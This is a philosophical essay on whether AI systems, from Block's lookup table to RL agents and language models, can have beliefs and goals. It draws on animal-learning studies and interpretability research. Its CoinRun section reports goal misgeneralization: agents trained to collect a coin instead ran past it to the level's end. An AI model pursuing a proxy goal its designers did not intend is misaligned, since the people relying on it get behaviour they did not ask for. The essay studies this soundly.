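He also suggested that a smaller table with some conversational tricks might do as well as a typical person, who gets bored and misreads things. McDermott objected that nobody had shown how to shrink the table enough without doing serious research on language and knowledge. A program built on that research might not be obviously mindless.

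### Could the table have a mind?

An interpretationist can reject Block's third premise. On this view, if we can predict the machine's replies by treating it as Aunt Bertha, and have no simpler way to predict them, we have good reason to say it believes what she would believe.

McDermott argued for taking this possibility seriously. He first ruled out a table written by people, because the judge would in effect be talking to the writers after a delay. Block disagreed, since the writers never hear the judge's questions. McDermott supposed instead that scientists had written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, except perhaps for consciousness. The program runs a loop in which it reads a remark, updates its stored beliefs and replies.

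Programmers sometimes speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, which means writing out several rounds in sequence so that the computer goes back to the start less often. Since the conversation lasts only an hour, someone with unlimited space could unroll this loop completely and work out in advance the reply to every possible series of remarks, which would produce Block's table. No step changes how the program replies, and McDermott saw no point at which it would stop being intelligent. He concluded that if the original program had beliefs, the table does too.

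However, something important is lost when the loop is unrolled, even without a sharp boundary, just as men go bald although no single lost hair makes them bald. The original program might have a single record that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, and use it whenever he comes up. If someone changed the name in that record to Frank, all her answers about her husband would change. In the table, "Herb" appears separately in an enormous number of replies, so changing it in one place would alter only one sentence of one conversation.

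David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson made the related complaint that the machine's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. McDermott replied that the role differs only in detail. Interpretationists may agree, but representationalists could reasonably say that the unrolling destroyed both Aunt Bertha's belief about her husband's name and the record that held it.

The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes a behavioural account of intelligence, which leaves open how a system produces intelligent behaviour. He argues that inner representations explain only some forms of intelligence. On an account like this, we could presumably call the table's replies intelligent behaviour without saying that it believes anything. This makes Block's example less paradoxical, but it also means we can't tell from intelligent behaviour alone whether a system has beliefs.

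### "Only a fixed function"

People sometimes dismiss neural networks for a reason that sounds like Block's. A network's weights normally stay the same after training, so the network is only a fixed function from inputs to outputs and may seem no more capable of belief than a lookup table.

But every deterministic system is a fixed function of this kind if we count its history as input. Suppose a system starts in state *s*₀ and receives the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. One rule, *f*, gives its next state from its present state and input, and another rule, *g*, gives its output. Its first three outputs are:

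*y*₁ = *g*(*s*₀, *x*₁)

*y*₂ = *g*(*f*(*s*₀, *x*₁), *x*₂)

*y*₃ = *g*(*f*(*f*(*s*₀, *x*₁), *x*₂), *x*₃)

The right-hand sides contain only the starting state and the inputs, so the system's latest output is a fixed function of these, whatever it learned along the way. Suppose a rat gets pellets for pressing, falls ill after eating them, and then presses less. If its brain is deterministic, its behaviour is also a fixed function of its starting state and inputs. The same applies to a philosopher writing a book. If chance plays a part, the function gives the probability of each output instead. McDermott similarly points out that any digital computer running for a limited time can pass through only finitely many states, so we could in principle draw everything it might do as a tree like the one for Block's machine.

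The objection seems convincing because "fixed" can mean either that a function never changes or that behaviour doesn't adapt to circumstances. The wasp's routine is supposedly fixed in the second sense. But a function that never changes can still produce flexible behaviour if its input includes the circumstances.

A rat still differs from a network whose weights no longer change, because events throughout the rat's life can affect what it does next, while the network responds only to its current input. This limits the network's ability to keep new beliefs, but it doesn't show that the network has no beliefs. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, describing the task a model performs leaves open which algorithm it uses.

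### Storing answers and working them out

The same paper gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 and so doesn't include 13 × 12. A child who knows long multiplication can work out 3 × 12 and 10 × 12 and add the results. The child also uses a table of the 100 products of single digits, but only for steps that come up in every problem. With some rules for carrying, those 100 entries are enough to multiply numbers of any length. A table of finished answers would need 10²⁰ entries just for numbers of up to ten digits.

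Conversation works in a similar way. McDermott imagines a judge who says his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. Block's machine needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given, while a program that can store and retrieve the name needs only one set.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes reusable steps of this kind in small trained blocks, or sections of a network, that answer questions about chains of items. Each block amounts to a finite table showing which tests pass for each pattern of input. But a block can run repeatedly, and the paper offers proofs that all 23 blocks that learned the task handle chains of every length. The researchers broadened their method of proof three times after seeing which blocks it missed, though they left the direct tests unchanged. If the proofs are sound, a system can be a small table and still solve infinitely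 many problems that nobody stored in it.

Large language models are harder to classify. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that these models can reliably pass short Turing tests, but argue that they are not literally machines of Block's kind. The models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for memorising is limited, and they produce text that does not occur in their training data. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store a reply for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words.

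A network that doesn't store every conversation could still be fairly shallow. It might store many examples and treat each new input like the ones it most resembles. Statisticians call this interpolation, and it should work well on familiar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones. Superficial changes to a task can make language models' performance collapse, which is evidence that they sometimes work this way.

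In other cases they seem to do more. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which the subject was right next to the verb. The models still chose the correct verb form in new sentences where many words separated the two. In another study they cite, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. It had apparently been computing whether the subject was plural and using the result to choose the verb form. This is good evidence about one grammatical ability, but the same model might handle another task by recalling examples, so researchers have to test each ability separately, as with the rats' habits.

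### States that guide behaviour because of what they indicate

Reusable steps aren't enough for belief either, since a pocket calculator has them. Fred Dretske's account of belief also requires an inner state to guide behaviour because of what it indicates. He illustrated the difference with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant.

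Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, is violently sick, and avoids orange-and-black butterflies from then on. Even before the illness, a certain state occurred in the jay's brain when it saw such wings. The state indicated the wings in that sense, but it didn't stop the jay from eating. The illness changed the connections in the jay's brain so that this state made it hold back. The state gained this influence because it had indicated the kind of butterfly that made the jay sick. Dretske would say it now has the function of indicating such butterflies. It can also misrepresent, for example if a falling leaf sets it off.

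Dretske thought that the individual had to acquire this arrangement by learning. If a bird hatches with an aversion to orange-and-black wings, natural selection explains why such birds are common. But nothing in this bird's own life has made its internal state cause avoidance because of what that state indicates, so he would call the avoidance an instinct, not the result of a belief.

Block's table fails this requirement because its programmers chose every reply before it received any remarks. But Dretske and Block would disagree about an exact copy of a person that formed by chance a moment ago. Its inner processing would be as rich as anyone's, which should satisfy Block. On Dretske's view, it would have no beliefs because it has never learned anything, but this seems hard to accept when the copy could get up and ask for directions to the station.

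### Does training count as learning?

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections to the weights. An extremely simple spam filter shows how it works. An inner unit, *h*, is 1 when an email asks for a password and 0 when it doesn't. The filter multiplies this by a weight, *w*, to give a score, *y* = *wh*. Each training email has a label, *t*, which is 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. To reduce the squared difference between the score and the label, the training procedure changes the weight after each email:

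new *w* = *w* + 0.1 × (*t* − *y*) × *h*

Suppose *w* starts at 0. If the first email asks for a password and is spam, *w* rises to 0.1. Another email like it raises *w* to 0.19. Emails that don't ask for a password leave *w* unchanged, because *h* is 0. If nine out of ten emails that ask for a password are spam, *w* will eventually hover around 0.9.

The unit's influence on the score therefore comes to match how reliably it indicates spam. This is very close to what Dretske required. In larger networks, training also shapes what the inner units respond to, but it still adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) accepts that systems trained in this way satisfy Dretske's criteria for agency, because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs.

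It is less clear what the states indicate. If users label newsletters as spam merely because they are tired of them, the filter's units will gain their influence by indicating what annoys users. A language model's initial training corrects its predictions of the next word, so a state that indicates a plural subject fits Dretske's account well. A state that carries information about Paris is a harder case, because its function might be to indicate facts about Paris or only what people tend to write about it. Millière and Buckner warn against assuming that a model trained to predict words does nothing else. They also note that developers later train models to follow instructions and behave in ways people prefer. This could give some states other functions, though we would have to find out which.

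In one respect, gradient descent is more like individual learning than like evolution. A single network's errors change its own weights, whereas evolution changes which individuals a population contains. Unlike a rat, which has to press the lever and see what happens, gradient descent calculates how a slight change to each weight would have affected the error. This difference shouldn't matter to Dretske, as long as what a state indicates explains why its influence changes.

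Training is more like evolution in other ways. It usually starts from random weights and has to supply basic abilities that animals largely inherit. Most of it is over before anyone uses the system. Companies copy the finished weights onto many computers, and a new copy has had no training of its own. Dretske should deny that a copy has beliefs if each one is a new individual, because its states would then resemble the instincts of a newly hatched bird. If all the copies are the same learner, they can all have beliefs.

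Two copies of a network may have the same weights and respond identically to everything, so it seems arbitrary to say that only the copy running on the computers used for training has beliefs. Dretske could relax his requirement and let a copy inherit functions from the network that learned them. But then he would need another reason to exclude the bird that inherited its aversion from its ancestors.

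Butlin thinks that meeting Dretske's criteria isn't enough to make a system an agent. The spam filter learned by supervised learning, in which each example comes with the correct answer. Butlin says that systems trained this way merely learn to give better outputs in response to individual inputs. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, also takes account of what an output leads to. How the spam filter classifies one email during training doesn't affect which email it gets next. So nothing in its training led it to represent any outcome as something to bring about, and like the classifier that labels crumpled shirts, it has no desires for a belief to combine with.

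## Reinforcement-learning agents whose goals or surroundings change

A chess program's move affects what it has to deal with next, unlike a spam filter's verdict on an email. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train systems for problems like chess. The system, called an agent, receives the current state of its surroundings and produces an action. It then receives a new state and a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been correct. The training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over a whole game or task, which may mean giving up some reward now to reach a better position later.

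### Stored values and predicted outcomes

An agent called DQN, which Butlin uses as an example, learned to play Atari video games at about human level from the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. It used a method called Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the procedure corrects the estimate:

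new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*R* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and *a*′ is the best action there. The number *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and *α* sets the size of the correction. Suppose that picking up a key gives no reward, but the key opens a door to a room with treasure. When the agent first takes the treasure, the value of taking it goes up. The next time the agent opens the door, the value of opening it also goes up, because it leads to a state that is now valuable. Later, the value of picking up the key goes up too. The agent learns to pick up keys without predicting that a key will lead to treasure.

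Q-learning is called model-free because the agent has no model of what its actions lead to. A model-based agent learns separately which state each action leads to and how much reward each state brings. One such program, R-Max, stores these in two tables. Before acting, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action in the sequence with the largest total reward.

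The two kinds of agent may behave identically until a reward changes. Suppose an agent can press a lever, which always brings food pellets worth 10, or pull a chain, which always brings sugar water worth 6. After enough practice, both kinds value the lever at 10 and the chain at 6, so both press the lever. Then, while the agent is away from the lever and chain, the pellets become worthless.

| | Value of lever | Value of chain | Choice |
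|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents before the change | 10 | 6 | Lever |
| Model-free agent after the change | 10 | 6 | Lever |
| Model-based agent after the change | 0 | 6 | Chain |

The model-based agent looks up what the lever brings, finds that pellets are now worth 0, and switches at once. The model-free agent has stored only the number 10 for the lever, which contains no information about pellets. That number changes only after the agent presses the lever and gets a worthless pellet. If *α* is 0.1 and nothing follows the pellet, each press reduces the stored value by a tenth, to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and then 5.90. The agent switches to the chain after five worthless pellets.

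When Adams and Dickinson tested their rats, pressing the lever delivered nothing. A model-free agent would press less and less in such a test, but its pressing would decline at the same rate whether or not its pellets had lost their value. So it couldn't reproduce the difference between their two groups of rats.

Some agents combine both kinds of value. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of choice that averages the two with a weight *w*, which runs from 0 for a purely model-free agent to 1 for a purely model-based one. If *w* is 0.5, the lever is now worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the agent switches to the chain. If *w* is 0.3, the lever is worth 7, and the agent keeps pressing it even though it does some planning.

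The model-based agent has the structure that Heyes and Dickinson looked for in rats. It has separate records of what pressing does and what pellets are worth, and neither would make it press without the other. It even meets Starzak and Newen's demand that information should combine with different desires, since it can use the same record of what the lever does whatever it currently values. But one rule, with a setting for the value of each food, covers everything this agent does, so Bennett would presumably deny that it has beliefs. Since such a simple agent can pass a devaluation test, passing is more impressive in an animal because we already know that the animal can do many other things.

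### Planning and habit in one brain

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that brains use both methods, and that this explains why rats have both goal-directed actions and habits. They associated planning with the prefrontal cortex and stored values with the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation however much they practise, while rats with damage to certain prefrontal areas are insensitive to it even after moderate training.

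Daw and colleagues wanted to explain why control passes from one system to the other. A planner makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about an outcome immediately changes the value of every action that leads to it. Stored values take longer to become accurate. But a planner must search through branching possibilities, and the researchers assumed that each step of the search adds some error. In their simulations, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. At first this is the planner's estimate, but after long practice it is the stored value of pressing the lever.

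The same reasoning explains two exceptions. If a rat has two actions for two foods, it has less experience of each, so the planner keeps its advantage for longer. If an action is only one step from the food, such as putting its head into the food tray, the search is short and adds little error. In both cases the simulated rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training, as real rats seem to, though the researchers acknowledged that the food-tray evidence was less persuasive.

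Some of the later findings are harder to explain. Both groups of children in the butterfly experiment divided their experience equally between two actions, but only those who had been able to choose between the butterflies remained sensitive to devaluation. The planner should also have been in control at the start of training, but Iguchi's rats were insensitive to devaluation at that stage.

If Daw and colleagues are right, a rat that presses from habit may still have the information that pressing brings pellets, because both systems keep producing estimates and the planner just no longer controls this action. On the other explanation of habits, an animal that never stops pressing loses track of whether pressing makes any difference, so the belief itself weakens.

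### Do these agents act for goals?

DQN would fail a devaluation test, but Butlin argues that it is still an agent with goals, in a more basic sense. He holds that a system is an agent if it meets two conditions:

- At least some of its outputs depend on the input it receives, and they do so because of a process that involves learning.
- This process is sensitive to instrumental value. It uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

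DQN qualifies because it learned to choose actions that earn no points themselves but lead to positions where it can score. R-Max also qualifies, because it looks ahead. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmers doesn't qualify, because it hasn't learned anything. A program that only has to find out which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't qualify either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't qualify, because its outputs during training didn't affect what it had to predict next. This leaves open whether language models qualify after further training by reinforcement learning.

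Engineers often stop training an agent once it performs well enough, and it then runs on what it has learned. Butlin still counts it as an agent because its outputs result from the right kind of learning.

He doesn't mean that all these agents have goals in mind, and he points out that his account isn't meant to separate goal-directed action from habit. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) reserves something closer to ordinary action for agents that search forward with a model of their surroundings, which he thinks we may reasonably describe as acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes a similar ability, modelling what would result from possible actions, necessary for agency of any kind. Whatever we call DQN, its stored values represent amounts of reward and not outcomes, so it is hard to find a desire in it if a desire represents an outcome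 as something to bring about.

Butlin's reliance on history also has an odd consequence. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in many positions and train a second network by supervised learning to do the same. Even if the two networks play identically, Butlin counts only DQN as an agent, because the copy only learned the right output for each input. An interpretationist would find this arbitrary. Butlin argues that if we ignored history and looked only for reasoning at the moment of choice, we couldn't distinguish DQN from an image classifier, because neither reasons much before it responds. That is true, but someone who doubts that DQN has goals could agree and conclude that neither system has any.

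Another objection is that DQN may only be serving its programmers' goal, as a mousetrap serves a householder's, because they decided that a high score was good. But evolution gave rats their taste for sugar, and we don't conclude that a rat's desire for sugar belongs to evolution. DQN's designers also didn't need to know how to play the games well. Butlin mentions this kind of independence from the designers' knowledge as a possible reason to require learning.

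The rat and DQN differ in a more serious way. When a rat stops liking pellets, something in the rat has changed. In DQN, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the weights. If engineers stop training and then decide that a low score is better, nothing in the agent changes, and it keeps scoring as highly as before. So the reward can explain how the agent came to behave as it does without being something the agent now wants. R-Max is a better candidate for wanting its reward, because it keeps a table of rewards and consults it before every action.

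### A network that learns after training has stopped

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, showed that an agent can adapt to something new even when its weights no longer change. They used a recurrent network, which can carry information forward because its activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next. At each step, the network also received its previous action and the reward that followed.

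In the simplest experiment, the network repeatedly chose between two options, each with some probability of giving a reward. These probabilities changed from one episode to the next, so each episode was a new problem. The researchers trained the network on many such problems with a model-free method, then froze its weights and tested it on more of them. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems.

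The weights stayed the same throughout a new episode, so the network's activity must have recorded which option was better. In the earlier notation for systems with a changing state, frozen weights fix the rules *f* and *g*, but the state *s* can still change after every reward. An agent with fixed weights can therefore still change its behaviour by learning from the results of its own actions. Training had in effect produced a second learning procedure inside the network, one that works much faster than the procedure that created it.

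An agent's memory may not need training. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) reports that agents can do well when their recurrent part stays frozen throughout training and the rest of the agent learns to use it only as a memory.

Wang and colleagues also tested networks on a version of Harry Harlow's experiment with monkeys. Each network saw two unfamiliar pictures, and choosing one of them brought a reward wherever it appeared on the screen. After six trials, two new pictures replaced them. Trained networks guessed on the first trial and then chose correctly, as Harlow's experienced monkeys did. These results come from the 14 networks out of 50 that reached the highest level of performance, so the training didn't reliably produce the ability.

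In another experiment, people and networks both learned faster when the payoffs kept changing than when they were stable. About 37 per cent of the network's units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Representationalists will find this more interesting than the behaviour alone, because these units carried information about the same feature of the surroundings that the network's learning speed varied with. But the correlation alone doesn't show that the network used the information.

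#### The signature of planning

Psychologists use a game called the two-step task to distinguish planning from repeating rewarded actions. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the player chooses between two actions. Action 1 usually leads to state 1 but sometimes to state 2, and action 2 does the reverse. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time.

A planner can be told apart from a model-free player by what it does after a surprise. Suppose you take the number 3 bus and it makes an unusual detour past a good bakery, which the number 7 normally passes. If you merely repeated whatever had worked, you would take the number 3 again, but if you knew the routes, you would take the number 7. Similarly, suppose action 1 unexpectedly leads to state 2, which usually follows action 2, and brings a reward. A model-free player becomes more likely to repeat action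 1, while a planner becomes more likely to choose action 2.

We can check the planner's reasoning with numbers. Suppose the usual transition happens 80 per cent of the time, state 1 pays out with probability 0.1 and state 2 with probability 0.9:

Action 1: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Action 2: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

People and rats usually show signs of planning in this task. So did the networks from all eight training runs, with their weights frozen after purely model-free training. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already described similar behaviour in a version of the task designed to make planning more worthwhile. Wang and colleagues also analysed the reward prediction errors of just one network, meaning the differences between the reward it expected and the reward it received. A planning algorithm's errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's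 errors, and a model-free algorithm's accounted for almost none.

This doesn't quite show that the network looks ahead. It had trained on the same task repeatedly, so it might have learned a rule such as "after a reward that follows an unusual transition, switch". An agent could follow this rule without representing where any action leads. Wang and colleagues found that choices from several trials earlier influenced the network as they influence rats, and they took this pattern to rule out one model-free explanation. But a rule that kept a running score for each state might still produce the same pattern.

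The experiment also did not test for desire, because it moved the reward but never reduced its value. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, it shows that the network is sensitive to what its actions lead to, but not that the network would stop working for a reward that had lost its value.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Even when an agent seems to be pursuing a goal, we may not be able to tell from its success which goal it is. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it, and an observer would probably have said that they wanted the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents often missed it and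 carried on competently to the end of the level.

After the change, the agents still avoided enemies and crossed obstacles, so the researchers distinguished these cases from ones where the agent died or got stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and also found that the agent typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle of the level.

The success rate can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The researchers thought that the small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It probably collected most of its coins because they were in its way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin completely would miss it,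 and their agents missed it less often. The coin may therefore have had some influence on them, though apparently not much.

Bennett thought that observing many episodes would narrow down the beliefs and desires that could explain an animal's behaviour. The CoinRun agents provided an enormous number of episodes, but "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" predicted the same movements in every training level. Only a level in which the two goals required different movements could show which description was better, just as moving the cricket was supposed to show what sent the wasp into her burrow.

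Even saying that the agent wants to reach the right-hand end may be an overstatement. It might just tend to run right and jump over obstacles, without representing the end. An experimenter could test this by building a level where the only route to the end starts by going left. If the agent took that route, there would be a stronger case that it wants to reach the end.

Butlin holds that an agent's goal comes from the feedback that shaped it, so an agent rewarded only for collecting the coin fails at its own goal when it runs past the coin. An interpretationist would say that its goal was never the coin. Whichever view is correct, the interpretationist's description is more useful for predicting where the agent will go next. The case also makes it harder to dismiss the agent as a mere instrument of its designers' purpose, since they wanted it to collect the coin and it did something else.

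More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the more the agents went for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough to make the agent follow the coin anywhere in the level. This is much better evidence that the coin matters to the agent, but it leaves other possibilities open, such as that the agent goes for anything that looks roughly like a coin.

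### Plans inside a Sokoban player

We can only guess at what happens inside the two-step networks and the CoinRun agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by model-free training, without being given a model of the game. Yet earlier researchers had found that agents of this type play better if they have to stand still for a few moves before starting, as if they used the time to think.

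Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers that extract a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so most of the information must have come from computation the agent had already done.

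When the researchers drew the results as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the agent began with a direct route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. The paths became more accurate while the agent had to wait for five moves. During training, the agent began to benefit from such waiting at about the time these representations became accurate.

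A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the agent's internal activity. They made levels with a short route and a long route. In half of the levels the agent walked the route itself, and in the other half it pushed a box along it. For the squares on the short route, they added the pattern of activity that the probe associated with never going there, and they added another pattern that pointed towards the long route. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

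| Layer of the network changed | Longer walk, trained probe | Longer walk, untrained probe | Longer push, trained probe | Longer push, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between untrained probes, and the 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs. But the differences are large, especially in the third layer, and are good evidence that these representations help control where the agent goes. Neither the two-step task nor CoinRun could show this.

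The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists largely of examples in which a better route replaces a bad one. The added pattern may also have worked by making the agent treat the short route as blocked, which would mean the pattern changed something more like a belief about the board than a plan. In either case, the agent used an inner representation to reach a solution.

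Dennett would be right to see more than a fixed set of movements here, because when Bush and colleagues closed off the short route inside the network, the agent still got the boxes onto the targets by other movements. Bennett thought that a creature with a goal should find some way of reaching it, even when we can't predict which way. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent planning in levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appear and disappear. They found signs of planning in another type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they don't claim that such agents can learn to plan in all surroundings.

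"Model-free" therefore describes how engineers built and trained the agent, and is a poor guide to how it behaves after training. A model-free method can produce an agent that only repeats actions that earned reward, or one that looks several moves ahead.

The evidence from the Sokoban agent is still weaker than the evidence from the rats in one respect, because Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route but not its aim. Adams and Dickinson changed what their rats wanted, and the rats then used what they already knew about the lever in a new way. Nothing in Sokoban gives the agent a reason to leave a box off its target, so we don't know whether its plans depend on wanting the boxes there or whether it can only make plans for pushing boxes onto targets. An experimenter could test this by training a similar agent on levels where a signal shows which targets currently count, then changing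 the signal after the agent has planned its route.

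## A language model that learns a task from its prompt

A language model can learn a new task without further training. If its prompt, the text it receives, contains a few worked examples, it will often handle the next case the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. Like the networks that learned which of two options gave more reward, the model holds what it learns in its activity, not in its weights.

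### How a fixed network uses its context

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token appears. Many layers then adjust this vector. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, followed by a block of artificial neurons, which processes each token's vector separately. The model uses the final vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

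An attention head works in three steps:

1. For each token, it uses its weights to calculate a query, a key and a value from the token's current vector.
2. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the larger the share *a* that its token gets. The shares add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to their shares, *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, and uses the result to update the current token's vector.

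Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". When the model processes "it", an attention head may give a large share of its attention weight to "class", and the vector for "it" then carries information about the class.

The weights determine how a head calculates queries, keys and values, but the share of attention each token receives also depends on the text, so the same weights move different information in different contexts. In later layers, the vectors contain information from several tokens, so the model can use intermediate results about an earlier sentence as well as its words. These results remain available while the model continues the text, but a new conversation normally starts without them.

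### When praise is labelled "negative"

Suppose a prompt lists film reviews with their labels reversed, so that "warm and funny" is labelled "negative" and "dull from start to finish" is labelled "positive". The last review, "I could happily have watched it twice", has no label. A model that relies on the usual meanings of the labels will label it "positive", while a model that has learned from the examples will label it "negative".

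Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six tasks, including judging reviews and detecting hate speech. They put 32 examples in each prompt and scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score 0 per cent. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 90.3 per cent with normal examples and 22.5 per cent with reversed ones. The GPT-3 models never fell clearly below 50 per cent. The reversed examples may have weakened the link between these models' answers and the ordinary meanings of the labels without reversing it.

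The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection with reviews. The larger models lost little accuracy, so they must have learned from the examples which label went with which kind of review. Further training to follow instructions made models better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following reversed ones. Google's PaLM followed the reversed labels often enough to score as low as 31 per cent against the original ones, while the versions given the further training stayed at about chance or above.

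Small models still have trouble with reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models, the largest with 12 billion weights. On one set of film reviews, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct label 92.5 per cent of the time after eight normal examples. After eight reversed examples, it gave the reversed label 52.6 per cent of the time. He concludes that examples in a prompt can't change what labels mean to such models. His main evidence is that no answer was both correct and in line with the reversal, but no answer could have been, because the reversed label is never the correct one. His figures show that the model followed the reversal about half the time. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which the reversed examples contradicted, so a model that kept to the ordinary labels may have been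 following the instruction.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports better results. On one group of tasks, every model tested learned reversed labels from the prompt, including some that don't rely on attention. Attention-based models improved most as the number of examples grew.

An invented word tests something slightly different, because the model has no old meaning to overcome. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes models that had to define a missing word from one sentence. For "this food [blank] the patient", where the original word was "revitalizes", an ordinary version of Llama-3 8B answered "a type of food". For "he is always well-[blank]", it answered "a type of wug", apparently because "wug" is a well-known made-up word. After training to learn words from context, the model answered "to make something more intense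 or strong" and "well-dressed". The first of these isn't a very good definition of "revitalizes", but it does treat the missing word as a verb.

### Copying a pattern or learning a rule

Some in-context learning is little more than copying. Suppose the name "Anna Kowalski" appears in a story, and "Anna" appears again later. An attention head in an early layer marks "Kowalski" as the token that came after the first "Anna". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, can then find "Kowalski" and make it more likely as the next token. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and her colleagues found that small models became better at using a long context at about the time in training when induction heads appeared, and got worse at it when the researchers disabled those heads.

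But copying can't explain everything. In an example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), the prompt pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy". A model then given "crick, crack" should produce "cruck", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Copying also can't fully explain the reversed reviews, because the new review may share no important words with the earlier ones.

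Other heads seem to carry information about which task to perform. To find them, researchers average a head's activity over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then insert this average activity while the model processes a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. Researchers call the combined activity of these heads a function vector.

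Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They gave the models ten examples of a task and disabled selected heads by replacing their activity with its average. Some heads do both jobs to some extent, so they also repeated the test, leaving out of each group the heads that scored highest on the other job. In this second test, for models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling heads at random, but disabling function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

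This contradicts Olsson's results less than it seems to. She measured how much easier words became to predict late in a long text, and Yin and Steinhardt found that this depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. They also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and none changed in the other direction. They suspect that copying helps a model develop the more abstract ability.

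Which heads matter also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences of tokens no better than chance without their induction heads. Even copying depends on more than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that disabling the block of neurons in the same layer as the strongest induction head hurt copying about as much as disabling the head, or more. In one small model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head.

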